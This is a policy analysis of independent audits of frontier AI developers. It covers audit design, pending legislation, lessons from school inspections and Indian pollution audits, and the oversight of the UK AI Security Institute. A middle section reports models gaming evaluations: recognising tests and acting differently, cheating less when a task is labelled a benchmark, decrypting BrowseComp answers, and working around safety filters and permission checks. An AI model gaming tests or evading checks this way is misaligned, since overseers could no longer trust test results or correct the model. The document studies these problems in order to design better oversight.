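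New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

California has twice come close to requiring annual audits of AI developers. The governor vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State legislators then moved from holding developers liable for harm towards making them publish more information, with bills in California, New York and Michigan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A summer 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would still have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law dropped the requirement.

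The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits cover matters such as illegal content and risks to users, but not how a company trains or protects its AI models.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

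The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a much longer draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. One difference was that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, so it would not have covered a small company with a very capable model.

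The July bill would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Supporters hoped this would create a new industry. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition might bring in more auditors, which the field badly needs, but it might also let developers pick the most lenient one unless somebody checks the auditors' work.

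The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the bill would also have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing. Trahan has since revised it, and Transformer reports that the December version, like the other two proposals, would not override stronger state laws. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor would have no federal threshold for deciding whether a developer passes.

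Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which is closer to licensing than to inspection. Its weakness is that a developer can use a model internally for months before asking to release it, and several of the risks that worry Apollo and METR arise in that period.

The SAFE AI Act would address this most directly, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be more like bank examiners than METR's staff are, because the developer could not choose them or ask them to leave. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. But the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most would not apply until the summer of 2028.

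## How far can findings about schools be applied to AI developers?

Most of what researchers know about inspection comes from comparing large numbers of schools on the same tests. Leading AI developers are few, rich and quick to change, and the harms that audits aim to prevent may never have happened before. Some of these differences should make audits work better than inspections, but more should make audits work worse.

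### Harms that may never happen

Researchers can use yearly test scores to see whether schools improve after failing an inspection, but AI audits aim largely to prevent disasters that are rare or unprecedented.

Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and audits would halve that chance. The chance of ten years passing with no catastrophe would be about 60% without audits and about 78% with them. A decade without a catastrophe is the most likely result either way, so it would be very weak evidence that audits work.

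This mainly makes audits harder to evaluate, but it probably makes them less effective too. Muralidharan and Singh could test the pupils, so they were able to show that the inspections in Madhya Pradesh had achieved nothing. Useless audits of AI developers could continue for years without anyone finding out.

Counts of small incidents can partly replace test scores as a measure of whether an audit worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It states that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That could be up to 100 cases per million outputs, enough to see whether the number falls after an audit.

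OpenAI has used real incidents to write new safety tests, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. But both companies count their own incidents, and a company with few small incidents could still have a large one.

### A handful of companies

Luginbuhl and colleagues needed thousands of Dutch schools to estimate the tiny effect of inspection there, and five AI companies are too few to measure an effect that small. If a government picked two of the five at random to audit, those two would have the best safety records one time in ten by chance alone, because there are only ten ways to choose two companies from five. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty. No trial of this kind with five companies could achieve that, and league tables would be nearly as uninformative.

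For the audit itself, having few companies to cover is an advantage. Ofsted struggled to reach all its schools on time, and its inspectors usually stayed a day or two. An audit body covering five companies could keep staff in all of them all year and would not need warning signs to decide which to visit. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. They found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a few firms dominated the market.

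An auditor with five possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. Stein and colleagues summarise earlier research suggesting that auditors are lenient when the company they audit decides whether to hire them again. This problem hardly arises with schools, which don't choose their inspectors. If developers don't choose their auditors either, audits should work better than inspections because there are so few developers, though this would be harder to prove.

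### Six releases in seven months

A school may need a year or more to improve its mathematics teaching, whereas Anthropic published a system card or announced a model about every six weeks on average between April and November 2026. It published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

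METR's latest review of Anthropic's Risk Report covered the models the company had in mid-July. Anthropic released three more models before METR published the review on 5 November, although it may already have had the first of them in July. It released another on 9 November.

Frequent small releases can also hide a large change. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons, on which each new model does a little better than the last. Mowshowitz doubts these tests will show in advance which model crosses a dangerous threshold.

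AI models change faster than schools, which makes an audit of a model less useful than an inspection of a school. The speed matters less for an audit of the company, because if managers pressure the safety team to approve launches, they will probably still be doing so three models later. Speed also helps when a developer can fix a fault in weeks and let the auditor test the new version straight away.

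### Who has the evidence

An inspector who used to teach can judge a lesson about as well as the teacher can. Auditors of AI developers often know less than the people they question, and they have far fewer staff. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that public bodies in places as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for this work. METR's autumn study at Anthropic had the equivalent of two and a half employees.

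More staff would not give auditors access to data. OpenAI says that the most informative evidence about how its models behave comes from real conversations with users, which are private and generally unavailable to outside evaluators. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a test in which the company removes identifying details from real conversations, keeps the opening part of each and has an unreleased model continue from there. An auditor can't repeat this test without the conversations.

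Auditors have a resource that inspectors lack: they can run a model repeatedly. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations, many of them containing several conversations. The inspectors at Aslacton had two days and could not have lessons repeated on that scale. Even so, the difference in resources probably makes audits work less well than inspections, because the developer usually decides what the auditor can run and see.

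### Competition and Meta's special model

An AI developer that delays a model to fix a problem may lose customers to a rival. Schools also compete for pupils, but most are public services, and a state school can spend a term fixing a problem without losing investors. In Lazear's terms, a developer gains more from neglecting safety than a school does from neglecting its record-keeping, so changing the developer's behaviour takes a larger penalty.

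Competition also gives developers a reason to look good on public tests. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The version that ranked second was different from the one Meta released. Meta's announcement disclosed in small print that the ranked version was experimental and optimised for conversation.

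LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later ranked 32nd. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

This was a contest for pleasant conversation, so it doesn't prove that Meta or any other developer would do the same in a safety audit. But it closely resembles window dressing in schools, and the only reward was publicity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

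Commercial motives probably make audits of AI developers less effective than school inspections at present. They could help if customers or insurers insisted on a good audit result, because developers would then compete to get one.

### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Head teachers can make a school look better than usual during an inspection. In an AI audit, even if the company is completely honest, the model might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and developers began reporting figures on it in 2025.

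*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts some of the early results. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was in a test in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the share of cases in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

By October 2025, models' ability to recognise tests was affecting what Anthropic published. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for three test scenarios that gave the model chances to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. The model had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

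These figures count only what a model writes down, so they miss any model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues, two of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this ability directly. They asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333).

They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For each of the three companies whose models they compared over time, the newest model did best.

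These scores are probably close to the most the models could achieve, because Li and colleagues asked them outright. A model that can spot a test when asked may never do so unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's normal traffic. The study also didn't measure whether the models behaved differently in tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 mentioned being tested about as often as earlier models. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. In one test, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well and nobody mentioned a test, but the tool's translation described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

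In other transcripts, the tool's output suggested that the model had recognised a test and misbehaved anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had chosen transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. They show that both reactions occur, but not how often each occurs.

Anthropic gave a rate for the next version. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the Mythos 5.2 card for the share of audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness seemed to influence a choice the model made:

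| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 depends on an AI judge's interpretation of the internal readings, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model behaved unusually well in 43% of its tests.

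### Does it change what they do?

The evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested is mixed. The best evidence that this awareness makes them look safer comes from Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers suppressed the model's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test.

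At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse, not better, in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

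The models that most often named the wrong purpose had the largest gaps. They somewhat resemble the English schools that produced documents no inspector had asked for.

A newer model may behave differently just because it sees the word "benchmark". In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, then added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of how AI agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds more widely, ordinary tests will make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is.

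A model might also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from evaluations of Mythos 5.1's dangerous abilities and found no sign of this. The check relied on another AI model reading the transcripts, so it could have missed a model that hid its intentions well.

Sometimes a model games a test without help from its developer. BrowseComp is a public test of how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

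Evaluation awareness probably makes audits work less well than school inspections. An inspector can reasonably assume that a school will look better than usual during a visit, but a model may look better or worse than usual during a test, so an auditor doesn't know which way to correct the result. This problem affects tests of the model more than checks on the company, and Apollo Research gives it as one reason for putting assessors inside developers. Researchers can at least look inside a model and try to turn off its suspicion that it is being tested, while inspectors have no equivalent method for school staff.

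### The case against the comparison

A critic of the comparison could argue that a frontier developer is more like a nuclear plant than a primary school. School inspection tries to raise the ordinary quality of many schools, and a class that has a bad lesson can have a better one the next day, but an AI accident could kill people who never dealt with the company.

On this view, the average effects measured in schools are irrelevant, because an audit programme that changed nothing at four developers but stopped a disastrous release at the fifth would be an enormous success. The school comparison could therefore mislead officials, who might see the tiny Dutch effect and decide that audits aren't worth paying for.

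Findings by Stein and colleagues give this argument some support. Public bodies were more involved in audits where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, and where the evidence was sensitive or expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. In 2024, Stein and colleagues thought it unclear where advanced AI belonged on this scale, but several of the conditions for greater public involvement seem to apply to it.

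However, Stein and colleagues assumed that audits are effective when the auditor suits the industry, and did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked. So nuclear power is closer to AI in the kind of risk, but the school research has better evidence on what people do when they expect an outsider to check their work. The critic is right that we can learn little about AI audits from the size of the effects in schools. But nuclear engineers probably prepare for an inspection in much the same way as head teachers do.

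### Which findings carry over

The findings that rest on general incentives should also apply to AI developers. People concentrate on what they expect an outsider to check, and some of that effort goes into appearances. People with other priorities tend to ignore recommendations that nobody follows up. Engineers with a launch date could easily file an auditor's report without acting on it, as happened with the improvement plans in Madhya Pradesh. The number of completed audits would be a poor measure of safety, just as the number of inspections was a poor measure of learning.

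The lesson from England's exempt schools, that warning signs can fail to identify weak schools, should also apply to AI developers. A developer controls much more of the data about itself than a school does, so an auditor has even less reason to rely on warning signs alone.

AI developers that fail an audit may improve afterwards, as English schools did after failing an inspection, though not necessarily by as much. The head of a school that failed could lose pay or their job, whereas a critical audit of a large company might not have consequences for any one person. Rosenthal's finding that results dipped in the year of a visit may also apply, if a small safety team has to stop its own work to answer auditors' questions. A wealthy company could hire more people to prevent this, though it might not want to.

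Whether unannounced audits work better than announced ones depends on the penalty and on how often a check finds neglect, and nobody knows either figure for AI developers. Nobody has measured the deterrent effect of school inspection either, so there is no estimate from schools to apply to AI developers.

The effect sizes should not carry over, because a gain of 0.1 standard deviations in mathematics has no equivalent in preventing a catastrophe. Nor should findings about school grades as a guide for parents, who may have dozens of schools to compare. The inspection timetable transfers worst, because at the pace of Anthropic's releases between April and November 2026, a four-year gap between audits would span more than thirty new models.

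## How should audits of AI developers be designed?

Anyone designing an audit has to decide who carries it out, how much warning the company gets and what happens after a bad finding. Research on school inspections bears on most of these choices, but nobody has tested any of them at an AI developer, so every recommendation involves some guesswork. The research is least helpful on who should choose and pay the auditor, because schools don't choose or pay their inspectors. The best evidence on that question comes from polluting factories in India.

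### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories, randomly chose about half of them and changed four things there for two years:

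- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

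At the other factories, the old system produced many false readings. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, and most of the readings were just below it. The back-checkers found 59% of factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

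The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison factories, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty comparison factories account for some of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

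Gujarat's old audit system already had safeguards like those now proposed for AI. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years running and could lose their licence for false reports. OpenAI has similar protocols for its assessors, covering conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules are sensible, but they failed in Gujarat while factories still chose their own auditors.

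We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes mattered, because every chosen factory got all four. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, since auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as it began. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

A more serious problem for AI is that the Gujarat auditors measured something physical. A back-checker could sample the same pipe within a couple of weeks and expect a similar number. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in the same way, since a second team can rerun a test on the same model or count the former employees who can still log in. But two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether managers put pressure on the safety team, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will write. Accuracy bonuses should therefore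 be limited to things that people can count. Auditors should also save the logs and the model version they used, so the back-check team examines the same evidence.

The Gujarat result also supports using a pool for AI audits. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool by expertise and funding audits with a mix of public money and industry fees. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding this work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, so money need not be the obstacle.

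Auditing without pay, as METR and Transluce have done, solves only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. Whoever runs the pool should therefore set the terms of access as well as choose the auditor. Otherwise a developer can offer less access than it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports this worry about OpenAI's pilot.

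Random assignment would be wasteful if each new auditor spent months learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, and two or three years seems reasonable for AI. A developer could still object to a particular auditor on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, but whoever runs the pool would decide. Developers can also refuse to join, which is a bigger problem, so a pool needs either a law or an agreement among the leading companies.

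### What should follow a bad finding?

When auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly, factories changed their behaviour mainly where the regulator punished the violations it learned about. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity over 70% of the time when a factory polluted at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a factory was less than 50% over it. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

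The school evidence suggests that inspections work better when their findings have consequences. English schools improved after failing inspections, while schools in Madhya Pradesh ignored inspections that carried no consequences. This evidence is moderate because no trial has varied the consequences alone. Developers should nevertheless agree before the audit what each kind of finding will trigger, as Stein and colleagues also recommend. A minor fault might get a repair date, a serious one might have to be fixed before the next release, and a dangerous one might require staff to stop using the model until an auditor confirms the repair.

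The drawback is delay, which is serious when rivals release models every few weeks. A heavier penalty also gives engineers more reason to hide things. Ofsted used to give schools some credit for an accurate self-evaluation, and auditors could similarly be more lenient about faults that the company reported itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without good reason. Transluce plans to publish which access it requested from OpenAI and which requests OpenAI declined, which would let readers draw such conclusions too.

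Head teachers in England lost pay and jobs over bad inspection grades, and harsher penalties didn't seem to produce larger improvements. If an audit of an AI developer finds a fault, it would be better to delay a release than to punish the manager responsible, unless that manager concealed the fault.

Follow-up has the best support of anything in the school research, mainly because of the text-message trial in Tanzania, though that trial was fairly small. An AI auditor should name one person responsible for fixing each problem, then return after about three months and again after a year to see whether the change lasted.

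The later visit should also check something that nobody asked the company to fix but that is closely related to the original fault. If an auditor found that one internal tool kept no record of what AI agents did with it, the company will probably have turned on records for that tool. A year later, the auditor should check whether newer tools keep them too. By then the company will have replaced the model the auditor first examined, but it will probably have kept the habits that caused the fault.

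### Warning and timing

Lazear's model suggests that auditors should announce checks on duties that take a lot of effort and make surprise checks on duties that take little. A company needs months to build a good system for monitoring its AI agents, and it may put this off unless it knows an auditor will check. It can cancel a former employee's password in a minute, so even a modest risk of a surprise check may be enough to get it to do so.

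This advice rests mostly on theory, with some evidence from exams and speed traps. Secret checks may achieve nothing if penalties are mild, so auditors should announce more areas in advance until audits have real consequences. Surprise checks also interrupt people's work, although auditors who work on site can ask for a log file without causing the upheaval of a school inspection.

A company shouldn't see the tests that an auditor uses to check its models for deception, even if it knows that the tests will happen. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run them in a secure environment that the company can't observe, because otherwise it could prepare its next model for the questions. Hiding the tests from the company won't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

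Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment every six or twelve months for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. That seems about right, and it would avoid the long gaps between inspections in which head teachers in England could relax.

Auditors also need to react to events. Waiting for a public release is often too late because, as Apollo Research argues, some of the worst risks arise during internal use. Good triggers for a review would include the first internal use of a much more capable model, the removal of an important safeguard and any serious incident. METR has published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after an AI agent misbehaves. The auditor should also be able to call a review, since a company that doesn't want one can decide that nothing important has happened.

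Automated monitoring can cover what changes daily, but the developer will quickly learn which numbers the auditor watches. When England exempted some schools from routine inspection, risk data probably missed weak schools among them, so auditors should never cancel a scheduled audit because monitoring shows no problems.

### Who may earn lighter scrutiny?

Even when auditors are scarce, a good result in an old audit is a poor reason to stop auditing the most careful developer. England exempted schools graded outstanding from routine inspection, and most of those that inspectors graded in the first year after the exemption ended lost the top grade, though tougher rules may explain some of the downgrades.

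Lighter scrutiny should apply to an area of practice, not a whole company, and last no more than a year. It should end early if the person in charge leaves or the system changes substantially. The area should also remain subject to random surprise checks. Anything more generous would leave auditors relying on the company's reputation, though a developer could fairly complain that this is a small reward for good work.

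### One grade or several findings?

An overall grade can hide excellent work, as at Brambleside, or make a quickly fixable problem look like total failure, as at Caversham. Similarly, an AI developer could protect well against theft but monitor its own agents poorly. The auditor should therefore publish a separate, dated finding for each area and state the level of assurance behind it.

No study shows that separate findings lead to more improvement than a single grade, and England's new report cards have not made inspection popular. A company might also advertise 39 good findings and play down the one serious problem. To prevent this, the report should open by stating plainly whether the auditor found anything dangerous enough to stop a release or internal use. This would give customers and insurers the information they need most, though they would lose the convenience of a grade.

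### Should auditors give advice?

A company is more likely to admit a problem to someone advising it than to someone judging it. But an auditor who designs a fix will later have to judge their own work, and one who sells advice has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept strictly separate from consulting, and they want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. They accept that the usual limit in other industries, 10% or 15% of fees, may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

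The school evidence on whether inspectors should also give advice is thin. Ofsted moved to stop its inspectors from selling practice inspections in response to an obvious conflict of interest rather than a study. Tanzania's inspectors gave advice as well as judgements, and their visits seemed to help when somebody followed up.

A workable compromise is for the auditor to explain the fault and what evidence would show that the company has fixed it, while other people work out how to fix it. This wastes some of the auditor's expertise in a field with few experts. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which mainly serves the company's own researchers, would count as advice under this rule, and OpenAI shouldn't present it as an audit.

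### Keeping the paperwork down

School heads in countries where inspectors concentrate on compliance with rules were the most likely to say that preparing for inspection was mainly paperwork. Preparing for audits that compare a developer with its own written safety framework could easily become mainly paperwork too.

Auditors should start with records that the company already keeps, and publish a list of documents they do not want. They should also report how many hours the company's staff spent on the audit. An audit that occupies a safety team of 20 for two weeks takes 200 working days. Nobody counts the staff time that schools spend on inspections, so it is hard to know whether inspection is worthwhile.

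Some documents are useful even if a company writes them only because of the audit. A manager who has to record why a model is safe to release may notice a gap in the argument. An auditor can often tell whether a document is useful by checking when anyone last opened it. If nobody has looked at it since the previous audit, the company can probably stop producing it.

### A year at one developer

Suppose an auditor divides a developer's work into 40 areas. Eight of them are difficult and important, such as protecting models from theft and testing for dangerous abilities. The auditor announces these eight in January and examines each during the year.

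The other 32 are simpler duties. At the start of each quarter the auditor secretly draws eight of them, and staff learn of a check on the morning it happens. Each duty goes back into the draw after it is checked, so staff can't relax after a visit. A separate team back-checks eight of the year's 40 audits, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. The staff times in the table are invented but show roughly what such a plan might need.

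| Work | Number in the year | Person-days each | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced audits | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| Surprise checks | 32 | 3 | 96 |
| Back-checks of announced audits | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Back-checks of surprise checks | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Reviews after major events | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Follow-up visits | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Total | | | 518 |

At 220 working days a year, that is just under two and a half full-time people, fewer than METR now has at Anthropic. The figure excludes automated monitoring and the developer's own staff time.

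Each of the 32 simpler areas has a one in four chance of being checked in any given quarter. On Lazear's reasoning, the developer will keep an area in order if the penalty for neglecting it is more than four times what the developer saves by neglecting it for a quarter. If auditors notice only half of the faults, the penalty has to be more than eight times the saving. About ten areas would go a year without a check, and about three would go two years. The auditor should therefore add any area that has gone unchecked for two years to the announced list.

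In one of the surprise checks, the auditor might test whether the company cancels people's access when they leave. The auditor might get a list of 50 recent leavers from the security team and find that four could still log in a week after leaving. The company would then have ten working days to send a plan for fixing the problem, and the auditor would return after three months to check a new list of leavers.

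If the back-check team draws this area, it asks the payroll department for the names instead. Suppose it finds nine people the original audit missed who could still log in. The auditor may have been careless or too friendly, or the security team's list may have left out contractors.

### How could researchers tell whether audits work?

Suppose six developers agree to take part in a study, and auditors visit three of them. Comparing the two groups would be almost useless, because even the best possible result, with all three audited developers doing better than the other three, would happen by chance one time in 20.

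Six developers with 40 areas each have 240 areas in total, if a subject such as protection against model theft is counted separately at each developer. Researchers could randomly choose 20 areas at each developer to audit between January and March, and leave the other 20 until October. This schedule would replace the ordinary plan for the first year.

In September a separate team would check all 240 areas for serious faults, ideally without knowing which ones auditors had visited. Where possible, the team should use counts, such as the share of AI agents' actions that a monitoring system records. At three person-days per check, this would take a little over three people working for a year. Each company supplies the same number of early and late areas, so a generally careless company would affect both groups equally.

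If half of the unaudited areas had a serious fault, and the areas were independent, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The study would detect a fall in the share of areas with a serious fault to 32% about four times in five, but would usually miss a fall to 45%.

But an audit of one area can change another, which is called spillover. Suppose early audits reduce faults from 50% to 30%. If engineers then use the same methods to fix some systems in the areas still waiting for an audit, and faults there fall to 40%, the study would find an effect of 10 points when the true effect was 20. If managers instead pull staff off the waiting areas to make repairs, and faults there rise to 60%, the study would find an effect of 30 points.

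Researchers could reduce spillover by assigning whole departments, rather than individual areas, to early or late audits. This would make the estimate less precise, because areas under the same manager tend to be good or bad together. If each company has ten departments with four areas each, and the correlation between areas in the same department is 0.3, the 240 areas would provide about as much information as 240 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 126, independent ones. The standard error would rise to about 9 points, and the fall would have to be about 25 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

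A mixed design could also measure spillover. At each company, auditors would audit every area early in three departments, half the areas in four, and none in the other three. Researchers could then compare the areas not yet audited in the half-audited departments with those in the departments that had no early audits. If the areas in the half-audited departments had fewer faults, the audits probably helped areas they didn't cover.

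That comparison still can't detect a change that affects the whole company. After one alarming finding, a chief executive might order every department to fix its problems, and the early and late groups would improve together. With 240 firms, researchers could leave some unaudited and compare them with the rest. With only six developers, and so only six chief executives, even a precise result would be weak evidence about how audits would work at a seventh.

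The study would also fail to measure most of the deterrent effect, since staff in every area would expect an audit eventually. Staff shouldn't know the October date, or they might clean up just before the September check. Some areas are too dangerous to leave unaudited for nine months for the sake of research. If auditors examined the five most dangerous areas at every company straight away, 210 company-areas would remain for the study, and it would lose only a little precision.

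Researchers need to draw these lots before regular audits begin, because once auditors have audited every area at every developer, no unaudited areas will be left for comparison.

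## How should public AI safety bodies be held to account?

Somebody has to run a pool of auditors and check their work. Governments will probably give much of that job to their public AI safety bodies, some of which already test models themselves. These bodies can also make mistakes, go easy on companies they depend on, or come under pressure from ministers.

### Who supervises them now?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and tells the government what it finds. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can rename it, move it or close it without a vote. They have already renamed and moved it. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a Commons committee chair that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on risks such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet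 Office, 2026) records that the prime minister moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, in July 2026.

The AI Security Institute's directors in November were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). No statute sets their term or the grounds for dismissing them, whereas Ofsted's chief inspector has a term of up to five years.

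The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded. In mid-2026 it put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. By comparison, Ofsted was spending £44 million a year on school inspections when the National Audit Office examined it in 2018. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises AISI another £120 million.

AISI can't make a company do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to new models before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any power to halt a model. None of the ten is about who checks AISI, though the National Audit Office can examine it as part of the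 government department it belongs to, and courts can decide whether it acted lawfully.

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. The department's inspector general and Congress's audit office can investigate it. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed giving it permanent legal authority and moving it out of the department.

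The EU AI Office has much more legal backing. It is part of the European Commission, which chooses its head, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models and fine developers. A developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate the office's work by August 2028, but the Commission will then be reviewing part of its own organisation.

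### How independent is AISI?

AISI's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill and on a foreign government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite reports that the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. Anthropic releases a model about every six weeks, so a gap that long could easily include a launch.

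A tester that could lose its access at short notice has a reason to soften its findings. Outsiders would need AISI's records to find out whether it has ever done so.

Many of AISI's senior people have worked for the companies it tests. In mid-2026 its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This is hard to avoid, because few people outside the companies know the models well. The government also receives benefits from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new public biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits go to a different body from AISI, but the same government sets AISI's budget.

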